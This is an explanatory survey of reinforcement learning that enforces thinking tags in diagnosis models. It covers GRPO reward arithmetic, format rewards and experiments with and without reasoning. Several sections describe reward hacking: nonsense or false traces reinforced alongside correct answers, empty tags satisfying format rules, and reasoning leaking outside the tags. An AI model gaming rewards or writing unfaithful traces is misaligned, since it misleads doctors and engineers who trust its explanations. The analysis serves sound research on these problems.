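# Enforced thinking tags in reinforcement learning for diagnosis: effects on accuracy and reliability

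## Diagnosis tasks, thinking tags and the rewards that enforce them

Large language models produce text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Since early 2025, many research groups have trained these models to diagnose diseases from patients' findings, or faults in slow mobile networks and failing software systems. A common method requires the model to write some reasoning between a pair of markers, called thinking tags, before it names the diagnosis. The text between the tags is called the reasoning trace.

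The requirement usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rates the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Part of the score is for the diagnosis and part is for the tags. How such training can affect accuracy and the trustworthiness of the trace depends on what the score covers, and in most of the systems below it covers very little of the trace.

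### Two diagnosis tasks

Structured diagnosis means inferring a cause or disease from a set of findings and giving the answer in a fixed form that a person or program can check. In a medical example from *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2025), a model called DiagCoT receives a chest X-ray and fourteen labels, including cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema, pneumonia, fracture and "No Finding", and must pick every label that applies. In one printed case, the model reasons first, then writes eight labels inside a second pair of tags that mark the answer. The reference answer has the same eight labels. A program can compare the two lists, and the comparison requires no knowledge of radiology.

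*Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2025) introduces TeleLogs, a dataset of simulated drive tests. In each test, a vehicle carries a phone past several 5G cells, and at some point the download speed falls below 600 megabits per second. The model gets the second-by-second measurements, the antenna settings and eight candidate causes, and has to put the number of one cause in a box.

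In the sample case, throughput is only 0.14 and then 13.23 megabits per second while the phone is attached to cell 919, and it recovers after the phone moves to cell 737. The trained model's trace goes through the candidate causes. The vehicle never exceeded 34 km/h, so high speed is unlikely to be the cause. The phone switched cells only once, which counts against frequent handovers (switches between cells). Both cells belong to the same base station, which rules out one type of interference. The trace ends at candidate three, that a neighbouring cell offered higher throughput and the phone should have switched to it earlier. The scoring rule requires only the three in the answer box.

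### Imitation and reinforcement

Two training methods produce models like these, often one after the other. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. Luo and colleagues write its loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\sum_{t}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},X;\theta)$$

Here $X$ is the input (the X-ray), $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the example, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each token of the example. If the example contains a reasoning trace, the model mostly learns to imitate that trace. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of reasoning examples about images in which the average trace is about 150 times as long as the average answer, so nearly all of the loss in ordinary SFT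 comes from the reasoning.

The quality of the examples therefore matters a lot. Sana and colleagues had two existing models work through each TeleLogs case, sometimes by eliminating causes and sometimes by assuming a cause and looking for contradictions. A third model kept only the attempts that reached the right cause and rewrote them in a short, fixed structure.

Filtering on the answer does not guarantee a complete argument, though, and neither does a tidy layout. Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, print a training example for a similar network case with seven candidates. The example runs four checks:

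- The top speed was 38 km/h, under the limit of 40.
- The cell gave the phone 177 resource blocks (slices of radio capacity), above the minimum of 160.
- There was one handover.
- The phone stayed within 86 metres of the cell.

These rule out four candidates. The example then names a fifth, an antenna tilted too far down, as the cause. The explanation doesn't mention the other two, a clash of cell identity numbers and a faster neighbouring cell, although the input contains the numbers needed to exclude the clash. A model that imitates this example learns a right answer with an incomplete argument.

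Reinforcement learning needs no example traces. The model generates its own outputs and the training adjusts the probabilities according to a reward. This works best where a rule can check the answer; Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the simplest version, in which a correct answer to a mathematics or coding problem earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Sana and colleagues use the same reward for network faults:

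$$R(\tau,c)=\mathbb{1}\big(\sigma(\tau)=c\big)$$

The whole output is $\tau$, the known cause is $c$, and $\sigma$ is a small parsing function that extracts the number in the box. The reward is 1 if that number matches $c$ and 0 if it does not, regardless of what the output contains outside the box.

This kind of reward is called an accuracy reward. A format reward is given for using the required tags, whatever they contain. Training with only these two rewards is called outcome-only training, because neither depends on the content of the reasoning. Some groups add a process reward, which scores the content or quality of the trace. Others use direct-answer (or no-thinking) training, where reinforcement learning requires the model to answer without any trace. This is the natural control condition for measuring what the thinking tags contribute.

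### The DeepSeek-R1 template

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) popularized the tags. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that the company skipped SFT because example answers written by people often leave out steps such as reflection and verification, so imitating them might hold a model back.

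Each training question went into a short template. The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, and states that the assistant first thinks about the reasoning process and then provides the answer. The reasoning goes between an opening and a closing tag made of the word "think" in angle brackets, and the answer goes between a similar pair made with the word "answer". Two rule-based rewards, with equal weight, did the rest:

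$$R=R_{\mathrm{acc}}+R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

DeepSeek-AI states a modest purpose for the format reward, which is to mark off the reasoning with tags so that people can read and analyse it more easily. The company chose to "intentionally limit our constraints to this structural format" to watch how the model developed by itself. It also declined to use a second neural network to judge the reasoning because, in its experience, such judges are prone to reward hacking, where a model finds outputs that score well without being good.

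Many groups copied the template because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results. During training, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. But the model used the tags throughout training, so these results cannot separate the effect of the tags from the effect of rewarding right answers thousands of times. They also come from mathematics, which is quite different from radiology.

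DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so when DeepSeek trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. The traces became easier to read but performance dropped slightly, so even a change as superficial as language can help the reader while making the model worse at the task.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

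DeepSeek-R1 and most of the diagnosis systems that followed it use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO first appeared in DeepSeekMath, an earlier DeepSeek paper. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model, which assigns probabilities to outputs.

For a question $q$, the current policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ generates a group of $G$ outputs, $o_1$ to $o_G$, and the scoring rule gives them rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. Each output then gets an advantage:

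$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In words: take the output's reward, subtract the average reward of the group, and divide by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. An output that beats its siblings gets a positive advantage. The training then looks for new parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

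$$\rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of output $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. If the advantage is positive, making the output more probable raises the objective until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$. If the advantage is negative, making it less probable raises the objective until the ratio falls to $1-\varepsilon$. These limits keep any single update from going too far. The last term subtracts a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over questions and sampled groups. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used sixteen outputs per question, and Sana and colleagues used eight.

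An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates advantages using a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO saves a lot of memory by replacing the value model with the group's average reward. Each answer's reward therefore counts only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same question.

In Sana and colleagues' setup, every token receives the reward of the whole output, so a word in the middle of the trace is reinforced or discouraged as much as the digit in the box. A reward that depends only on the answer can therefore change the reasoning too.

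### A worked example

Suppose that a model in training gives four outputs on the TeleLogs case above, where candidate three is correct, and that the format reward and the accuracy reward are worth one point each. (Sana and colleagues used no format reward; the case is theirs and the scoring is DeepSeek-R1's.)

| Output | Thinking tags | Answer | Format | Accuracy | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
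| A | present | right | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| B | present | wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | missing | right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | missing | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is 1. The squared deviations are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.71. Dividing the deviations by 0.71 gives the last column. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells out this version of the standard deviation, which divides by the number of outputs. Some software divides by one less than that number, which would make the nonzero advantages ±1.22. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.

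Outputs B and C receive the same reward, so the update treats them identically. B has the tags but names the wrong fault, while C names the right fault but lacks the tags. The difference matters a great deal to a network engineer, who needs the correct diagnosis.

The imbalance is worse on harder questions. If all four answers are wrong and two have the tags, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The model receives a full-strength update based only on the tags. With an accuracy reward alone, the same group would provide no training signal, which is a known weakness of the method. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) reports that most sampled answers to hard questions score 0, which leaves the model with little guidance.

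Later in training, when every output has the tags, two right and two wrong answers earn rewards of 2, 2, 1 and 1. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Without the format reward, the totals would be 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages would be the same. The format reward therefore contributes nothing to learning once every output has the tags, because adding a constant to every reward raises the mean by that constant and leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

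The format reward still discourages the model from omitting the tags. If four answers all give the correct diagnosis but one omits the tags, the rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1. The answer without tags gets an advantage of −1.73, and the other three get +0.58 each.

No rule inspects the content of the trace, so the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose two outputs both have the tags and the right answer. In one, the trace compares the throughput of cells 919 and 737 and concludes that the switch came too late. In the other, a paragraph of nonsense precedes the same boxed answer, 3. Both outputs earn 2 and get the same advantage, so training reinforces the nonsense as strongly as the analysis. If nonsense leads to fewer right answers on average, it will become less common over many samples, but only through the reward for the answer.

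Dividing by the standard deviation also has side effects. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is zero. When almost all the rewards are equal, the outlier gets a very large advantage, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. With sixteen outputs and a plain accuracy reward, a single right answer gets an advantage of about +3.9, compared with +1 for each right answer when half are right. A lucky guess with a worthless trace gets the same +3.9 if it is the only right answer in the group.

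### Stricter and looser ways of enforcing the tags

DeepSeek-R1 adds its two rewards together, but they can be combined in other ways. In *Patho-R1*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on six-option diagnosis questions about pathology images. The format reward is 1 if the output contains exactly one pair of thinking tags and one pair of answer tags, with no text outside them, and 0 otherwise. The combined GRPO reward is 0.1 times the format reward plus 0.9 times the accuracy reward if both are 1, and zero otherwise. The weights therefore don't make accuracy count more than format, because the total can only be 1 or 0.

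Zhang and colleagues also tried DAPO, a GRPO variant whose reward combines accuracy with a penalty for excessive length and has no separate format term. DAPO skips any question whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

Giving partial credit for tags is the gentler approach. Perek and colleagues give 0.25 for each of the four tags in its proper place and add an equally weighted point for an exact match with the reference answer. Their tasks are science and diagram questions, not medical ones, but the reward would work unchanged for diagnosis. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) trains models for hospital decision support. Its reward adds a score between 0 and 1 from a case-specific checklist to two terms for form, one for the overall structure of thinking followed by an answer and one that gives partial credit for well-formed tags.

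*ClinicalGPT-R1* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the harshest reward ordering. The model diagnoses diseases from patient records, and another language model judges whether the diagnosis is correct. If the model thinks before answering, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.1. An answer without prior thinking earns 0, even if it is correct.

The table below shows the rewards these rules give to the four outputs in the worked example. For Perek and colleagues' rules, we assume that the outputs without thinking tags still have both answer tags.

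| Rule | A: tags, right | B: tags, wrong | C: no thinking tags, right | D: no thinking tags, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perek and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Lan and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit breaks the tie between B and C in favour of the correct diagnosis, with GRPO advantages of about +0.45 for C and −0.45 for B. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the two still tie, but for the lowest advantage, so a correct diagnosis without thinking tags gets the same −0.58 as a wrong one. Lan and colleagues' rule ranks a wrong diagnosis after some thinking above a correct one without it, which rewards a model for writing a trace and gives it no incentive to learn whether it needs one.

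Under GRPO, these differences matter only while some outputs break the format. When all outputs comply, each rule in the table gives one reward for a correct answer and a lower one for a wrong answer, and the normalisation turns any such pair into the same advantages. The choice of rule should therefore matter mostly early in training, or for models that keep omitting the tags. Lan and colleagues use PPO, where the differences do not cancel exactly.

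How long that phase lasts depends on the starting point. A model that has already learned the format by imitation has little left to learn from the format reward. Perek and colleagues counted the outputs that lacked answer tags for three models on two sets of questions. After ordinary SFT, the share was already between 0.58% and 4.76%. GRPO brought it below 0.1% on the diagram questions for all three models. On the science questions, it was still between 2.6% and 2.9% after GRPO, and for one model it had risen from 2.33% to 2.58%.

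Some systems enforce the reasoning trace without rewarding it. Sana and colleagues reward only the boxed answer, and their models reason in a fixed structure because they learned it during SFT. Luo and colleagues add a format reward in the stage that trains the model to write X-ray reports, but their "precision reward" measures how much the generated report's wording overlaps with the reference report's. This is a weaker check than matching labels, since a report can share most of its words with the reference and still miss the finding that matters.

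None of the format rules requires the trace to contain anything true. An empty pair of thinking tags would satisfy the rule as Zhang and colleagues state it.

### Five different questions about a diagnosis

Claims that thinking tags make a model "better" or "more trustworthy" tend to treat several properties as one, and evidence for one property is often not evidence for another.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the final answer matches the known correct one. Sana and colleagues measure it with pass@1, sampling four outputs per case and averaging the share that are correct. Reliability is whether the result stays the same when the model answers the same case again, or when the case changes in ways that should not matter, such as renumbering the causes. Sana and colleagues measure this with maj@4, which counts a case as solved if the most frequent of the four answers is correct. A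 case with three right answers out of four contributes 0.75 to pass@1 and 1 to maj@4. Because maj@4 also depends on accuracy, a model that gives the same wrong answer four times scores zero despite being perfectly repeatable.

The other three properties concern the trace. Consistency means that the trace's conclusion matches the final answer. In the TeleLogs sample, the trace ends with candidate three as the cause and the boxed answer is three, so the output is consistent. The accuracy reward would have been the same if the trace had ended with candidate one and the boxed answer were still three.

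Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace reflects what produced the answer, and it is much harder to establish. The model may have reached its answer by eliminating eight causes, as the sample trace describes. Or the jump in speed after the switch to cell 737 may have been enough to fix the answer, and the eliminations may have had no effect on it. Both explanations fit the trace, so reading it cannot settle which is right. An experimenter has to change something in the trace or the case and see whether the answer changes.

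Plausibility is how convincing a trace looks to a reader, whether or not it is faithful or correct. Zhou and colleagues warn that language models can produce "plausible but unsupported explanations" of network faults, and their own training example shows how easily readers could miss a flaw. The example is neatly laid out, its four checks are correct and its final answer matches the label, but it omits two candidates. A high rating from a doctor or engineer is evidence that a trace is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer or would give the same answer if asked again.

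## Why reasoning before the answer could help, and what the reward leaves free

A model that reasons before its diagnosis could write many different traces for the same case, and some of them make the right answer more likely than others. Its chance of being right is an average over all of them. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, express this by treating the trace as a latent variable, a quantity that affects the outcome but that the training data don't contain. The data contain only the case $x$ and the correct answer $a^*$. With $c$ for the trace and $\pi_\theta$ for the model,

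$$\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x)=\sum_{c}\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c)$$

The first factor is how often the model writes trace $c$ for this case, and the second is how often the correct answer follows it. Reasoning helps if, after most of the traces it writes, the model answers correctly more often than it would by answering immediately.

If the reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for a case equals this sum. Training on the accuracy reward therefore means raising the probability of the correct answer, through any mixture of traces that does so.

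### What the update reinforces

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive the direction in which training moves the model when a question has a single correct answer:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c)\big)\Big]$$

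Here $J$ is the expected reward and $\nabla_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that increases a quantity fastest. The first term in the inner brackets makes the trace more probable, and the second makes the correct answer more probable after that trace. Both terms have the same weight, $\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c)$, so the effective reward for a trace is the probability that the correct answer follows it. The formula includes no other property of the trace, such as whether its statements are true.

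The probabilities of all traces add up to 1, so a trace can gain only at the expense of others. GRPO makes this explicit by subtracting the group's average reward. Suppose that a model writes three kinds of trace for the TeleLogs case, in which the phone should have switched cells earlier (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of trace | How often | Correct answer follows | Difference from average |
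|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the two cells correctly | 20% | 90% | +30 points |
| Assigns the cells to different base stations, which is false, then compares their speeds | 20% | 90% | +30 points |
| Restates the question | 60% | 40% | −20 points |

The average is 60%. Training makes the first two kinds more common at the same rate, because the false statement about base stations never made the model's answer wrong.

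A trace can contradict the answer that follows it. In an example from Zhou, Liu and colleagues, a trace ends with a total of 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. If the model writes 6 anyway, the update reinforces both the trace and the switch from 7 to 6. A model that usually follows its own traces should rarely do this, so the formula gives such a trace little weight on average. Some related methods train the correct answer at full weight after every trace, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues suspect encourages such contradictions.

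Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that the accuracy reward favours sound reasoning anyway. They call a trace correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, $\beta$ the chance after an incorrect one, and $p_c$ the share of traces that are correct. For large groups, the average GRPO advantages approach

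$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{(correct trace)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{(incorrect trace)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, training makes correct traces more common.

The argument is valid, but its force depends on the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $p_c=0.3$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.5$, the advantages are about +0.58 and −0.25. If $\beta$ is 0.85, they shrink to +0.10 and −0.04. Diagnosis from a short list of candidates could easily resemble the second case, since one measurement may reveal the cause however poor the rest of the argument is. The result is also an average over all incorrect traces, so training still reinforces a false trace that usually precedes the right answer, like the one in the table. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption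 can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

Their own training run supports both sides. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and had a smaller model judge the traces. The share of right answers with correct traces rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

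### When a reward-driven learner starts to think

The sum shows that good traces would help, but not why a model would start writing them. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies that question in general terms. A model-free learner adjusts its behaviour from rewards alone, without predicting the consequences of its actions and searching through them.

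Hanna and Corrado start from the Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning. An agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards worth less. They add a thought state $\tau$ and a set of thought actions. At each step the agent either acts or thinks. A thought action changes $\tau$ but yields no reward and leaves $s$ unchanged. For a language model, the thought state is the reasoning trace so far, and each new token in the trace is a thought action.

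In this setting the best possible policy never thinks. If it thought $k$ times before acting, its eventual reward would shrink by a factor of $\gamma^k$, and it would do better to take the same action at once. (The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise an agent might think merely to put off a penalty.)

A policy that is still learning is another matter. Let $v_\pi(s,\tau)$ be the discounted reward that the current policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ with thought state $\tau$. An improvement step chooses a thought leading to $\tau'$ when

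$$\gamma\,v_\pi(s,\tau')>\max_{a}\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v_\pi(s',\tau)\big]\Big)$$

Thinking is worthwhile when it improves the policy's later behaviour enough to outweigh the delay. The agent must therefore already behave better in some thought states than in others. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten positions and two thought states. The initial policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent switches thought state and then walks to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks directly to the goal without thinking.

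Two features of the proof limit how far it applies to diagnosis. It assumes a policy that can store the best action for every situation, which a network of fixed size may be unable to do for every possible patient. It also discounts future reward, so each thought lowers the return. Apart from an occasional length penalty, the rewards that diagnosis groups use don't fall as the trace gets longer, so they do little to discourage unnecessary thinking.

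Hanna and Corrado's first test checks whether language models meet the condition. They gave eleven models 1,000 sums of five four-digit numbers, with and without intermediate steps. Every model did better with the steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 5.1% to 96.1%, and Llama-2-7b from 0% to 48.8%. However, the experimenters wrote the steps, with correct partial sums, so the model had only one addition left to do. The test shows that a correct trace greatly improves these models' accuracy, but not that they would write one themselves, and no reinforcement learning followed.

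The second test does include learning. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid and can output the letters A, B or C, which have no effect on the grid. Hanna and Corrado trained it to imitate a player that output A before heading to the lower right corner and B before heading to the upper left. Then they rewarded it only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, a task it had never seen. They compared this agent with one that had the same pretraining but could not output letters, and with two agents without pretraining, one with letters and one without.

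Neither untrained agent learned the task. The pretrained agent with letters learned it much faster than any other agent, and by the end of training it output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second. So the thoughts were useful only because pretraining had linked each one to a skill.

The pretrained agent without letters also learned, but slowly. Hanna and Corrado found that a few moves in the same direction could trigger the same pretrained behaviour as a letter, so the agent had found ordinary actions that could replace its blocked thoughts.

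### Reasoning outside the tags

Language models do something similar. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied Qwen3 models, which can run with or without thinking. In no-think mode, the prompt already contains an empty pair of thinking tags, so the model goes straight to its response, but it can still reason there before stating the answer. The researchers trained three sizes of the model in this mode with GRPO on mathematics problems, then tested them on 90 competition problems with two attempts at each.

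For the largest model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy in no-think mode rose from 0.17 to 0.43. The average response grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" increased from 1.3 to 13 per response. The original model scored 0.74 with thinking switched on.

Zhu and colleagues used the original model to measure how much the new responses resembled thinking. A response scores high if its words are more probable after a think-mode prompt than after a no-think prompt. The think win rate is the share of pairs in which the trained model's response outscores one of the original model's no-think responses. It starts at 50% by definition and reached 94% for the 8B model. The internal activations also moved 56% of the way to think mode along the direction that separates the original model's two modes, but they changed by about the same amount in other directions.

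Zhu and colleagues tested whether the borrowed thinking caused the gain, which resemblance alone can't show. While the trained 8B model was writing, they reset a small part of its activations, eight dimensions per layer that distinguish the two modes, to the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 0.411 to 0.244. The untrained model scored 0.189, so the reset removed 75% of the gain. Resetting eight random dimensions removed none of it. The 75% is a rough figure because each condition had only 180 attempts, so the gain was 40 correct answers, of which the reset removed 30. The evidence is also limited to one family of models and to mathematics.

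The sum over traces explains why this happens. Training reinforces text that raises the chance of a right answer, wherever the model writes it. In samples from the original model, right answers were already slightly more think-like than wrong answers in groups of the same difficulty, by 1.6 to 5.9 percentage points of win rate. Zhu and colleagues computed a single training step from such samples, and it moved the activations towards think mode. When they shuffled the advantages within each group, the movement disappeared.

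In an experiment that compares training with and without thinking, the direct-answer model may also be reasoning if it can write freely before its answer. The comparison would then measure the effect of the tags rather than the effect of reasoning, and equal scores would not mean that reasoning is useless. The first thing to check is the length of the direct-answer responses.

A stricter comparison prevents the model from writing anything before its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, did this by placing the opening answer tag immediately after the question. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 puzzle tasks, once with reasoning and once with direct answers. On some tasks, the reasoning model's trace had little influence on its answer after training and was too vague for another model to recover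 the answer from it. On those tasks, training with reasoning gave slightly lower accuracy than direct answering, by 0.053 on average. On the remaining tasks, it gave higher accuracy, by 0.18. Yu and colleagues sorted the tasks by how the trained model behaved, so the split explains the results better than it would have predicted them.

Even the strict design removes both the content of the trace and the extra computation from producing more tokens. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, separated the two by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy rose from 0.206 without thinking to 0.262 on one set of short factual questions, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on another. Real traces did better still over repeated attempts, but because filler also helped, a gain from thinking tags does not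 prove that the model used what it wrote.

### Predictions for diagnosis

The content of a reasoning trace comes entirely from the input and the model's parameters. It can therefore help only by combining findings or by bringing out knowledge that the model fails to use when it answers immediately.

The theory predicts the largest gains where the answer depends on several intermediate results. Examples include the TeleLogs cases and a patient record in which the diagnosis depends on the order of symptoms, a laboratory value and a drug. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the traces that influenced the answer tended to contain concrete intermediate results, such as the equations of two lines, stated before their intersection.

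Gains from reasoning should be small where the task is recognition. If a model's image processing registers an enlarged heart, the model needs only one more step to reach the label "cardiomegaly", and if it misses the enlargement, writing a paragraph about the heart will not reveal it. A fixed list of labels also helps a model recall what it knows, as a trace might. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in the order of the source text and in reverse. Without thinking, GPT-5 could produce 82.9% of the answers in the original order and 74% in reverse. When the models only had to pick the answer from a list, the reverse questions were no harder, because the models had stored the facts and the list was enough to help them recall the answers.

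Even simple questions can require more than recognition, however. Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helped with one-step factual questions. They saw no larger benefit on questions labelled as complex, although there were too few of those for a firm comparison. Calderon and colleagues reported that thinking raised Gemini-3-Pro's score by 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points on facts from popular ones. If the same holds for medical knowledge, a model that must name a rare disease without a list of options could benefit from reasoning first, even when the findings point directly to that disease.

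That only works if the model has the knowledge. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it when given the passage leading up to it. In models built for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models could not produce directly, but only 5–20% of those that were not stored.

A trace about something the model doesn't know may also do harm. Gekhman and colleagues checked the factual statements in traces against web searches. On one question set, 41.4% of traces with only true statements led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false statement. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions produce both more false statements and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between traces for the same question.

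## Training with and without thinking on medical images

If the argument above is right, thinking tags should add little to diagnosis from a single image, which is mostly recognition. Several groups have tested this by training the same vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) twice, once with a required reasoning trace and once without. Small models usually did better without the trace. The gap was often smaller in larger models, and on mathematics they did better with the trace.

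### Four ways to train one model

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, ran the most detailed comparison. Their images are not medical, but four of the researchers also worked on the main medical experiment, Med-R1, which borrows the design. They trained Qwen2-VL, an open model, in versions with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (2B and 7B). They used GRPO with no SFT beforehand, and they trained each model in four ways:

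- Thinking first: the tags and the two equally weighted rewards follow DeepSeek-R1-Zero.
- Reasoning after the answer: the rewards are the same, but the model answers first and then explains.
- Direct answer: the prompt tells the model to output the answer directly, and only the accuracy reward remains.
- Model's choice: the prompt asks the model to decide whether the question needs reasoning, and the format reward accepts either form.

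The direct-answer version gives a reward of 1 only when the whole output matches the reference answer. If the answer is "wrinkled", that single word earns 1, while "The fabric looks creased, so it is wrinkled" earns 0. Training therefore discourages the model from writing anything extra. This prevents it from moving its reasoning into the response, as Zhu and colleagues saw models do in no-think mode in mathematics.

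The table shows percentage accuracy on three tests. CVBench contains questions about the number, position and distance of objects in a picture. MathVista contains mathematics problems with figures, and PuzzleVQA contains abstract visual patterns.

| Test | Size | Thinking first | Reasoning after | Direct answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 2B | 70.36 | 73.65 | 76.76 | 77.03 |
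| CVBench | 7B | 80.36 | 81.61 | 80.67 | 81.65 |
| MathVista | 2B | 44.90 | 48.50 | 48.80 | 50.20 |
| MathVista | 7B | 64.60 | 62.00 | 59.10 | 64.70 |
| PuzzleVQA | 2B | 52.50 | 64.70 | 70.85 | 75.45 |
| PuzzleVQA | 7B | 66.60 | 80.45 | 80.65 | 85.05 |

The 2B model scored higher on all three tests when it answered directly than when it thought first. For the 7B model, the two methods scored almost the same on CVBench, but thinking first scored 5.5 points higher on MathVista. Most of that gain came from problems that need intermediate results. Word problem scores were 68.28 with thinking and 56.45 without, while textbook question scores were 65.19 either way.

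The puzzles don't fit this pattern. They look like multi-step problems, yet the 7B model scored 14 points higher without thinking. Li and colleagues suggest that the steps are visual and putting them into words introduces errors, or that a 7B model is still too weak at puzzles to reason about them usefully.

Image classification is closer to diagnosis, because the model picks one label from a list. Li and colleagues trained the 2B model on eleven collections of photographs, with four examples per class. Average accuracy was 81.25% with thinking and 84.39% without. Direct answering was more accurate on nine collections, equally accurate on one and less accurate on one. Over a third of the total gain came from one collection, of car models, where accuracy was 80.24% with thinking and 92.50% without. On the four collections where they trained both the 2B and 7B models, the advantage of direct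 answering shrank from 7.4 points at 2B to 4.6 at 7B.

Direct-answer training was also much faster. The 2B CVBench model took 599 minutes to train with thinking and 139 without, and the 7B model took 651 and 155. Training on ImageNet, one of the photograph collections, took 1,587 minutes with thinking and 94 without. Both methods made the same number of passes through the data, so with equal computing time the direct-answer model could have made several times more.

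When Li and colleagues let the models choose whether to reason before answering, each model came to treat nearly all questions of a given type the same way. The 2B model always answered directly. The 7B model reasoned on every mathematics problem and on 99.6% of CVBench questions, but on none of the puzzles.

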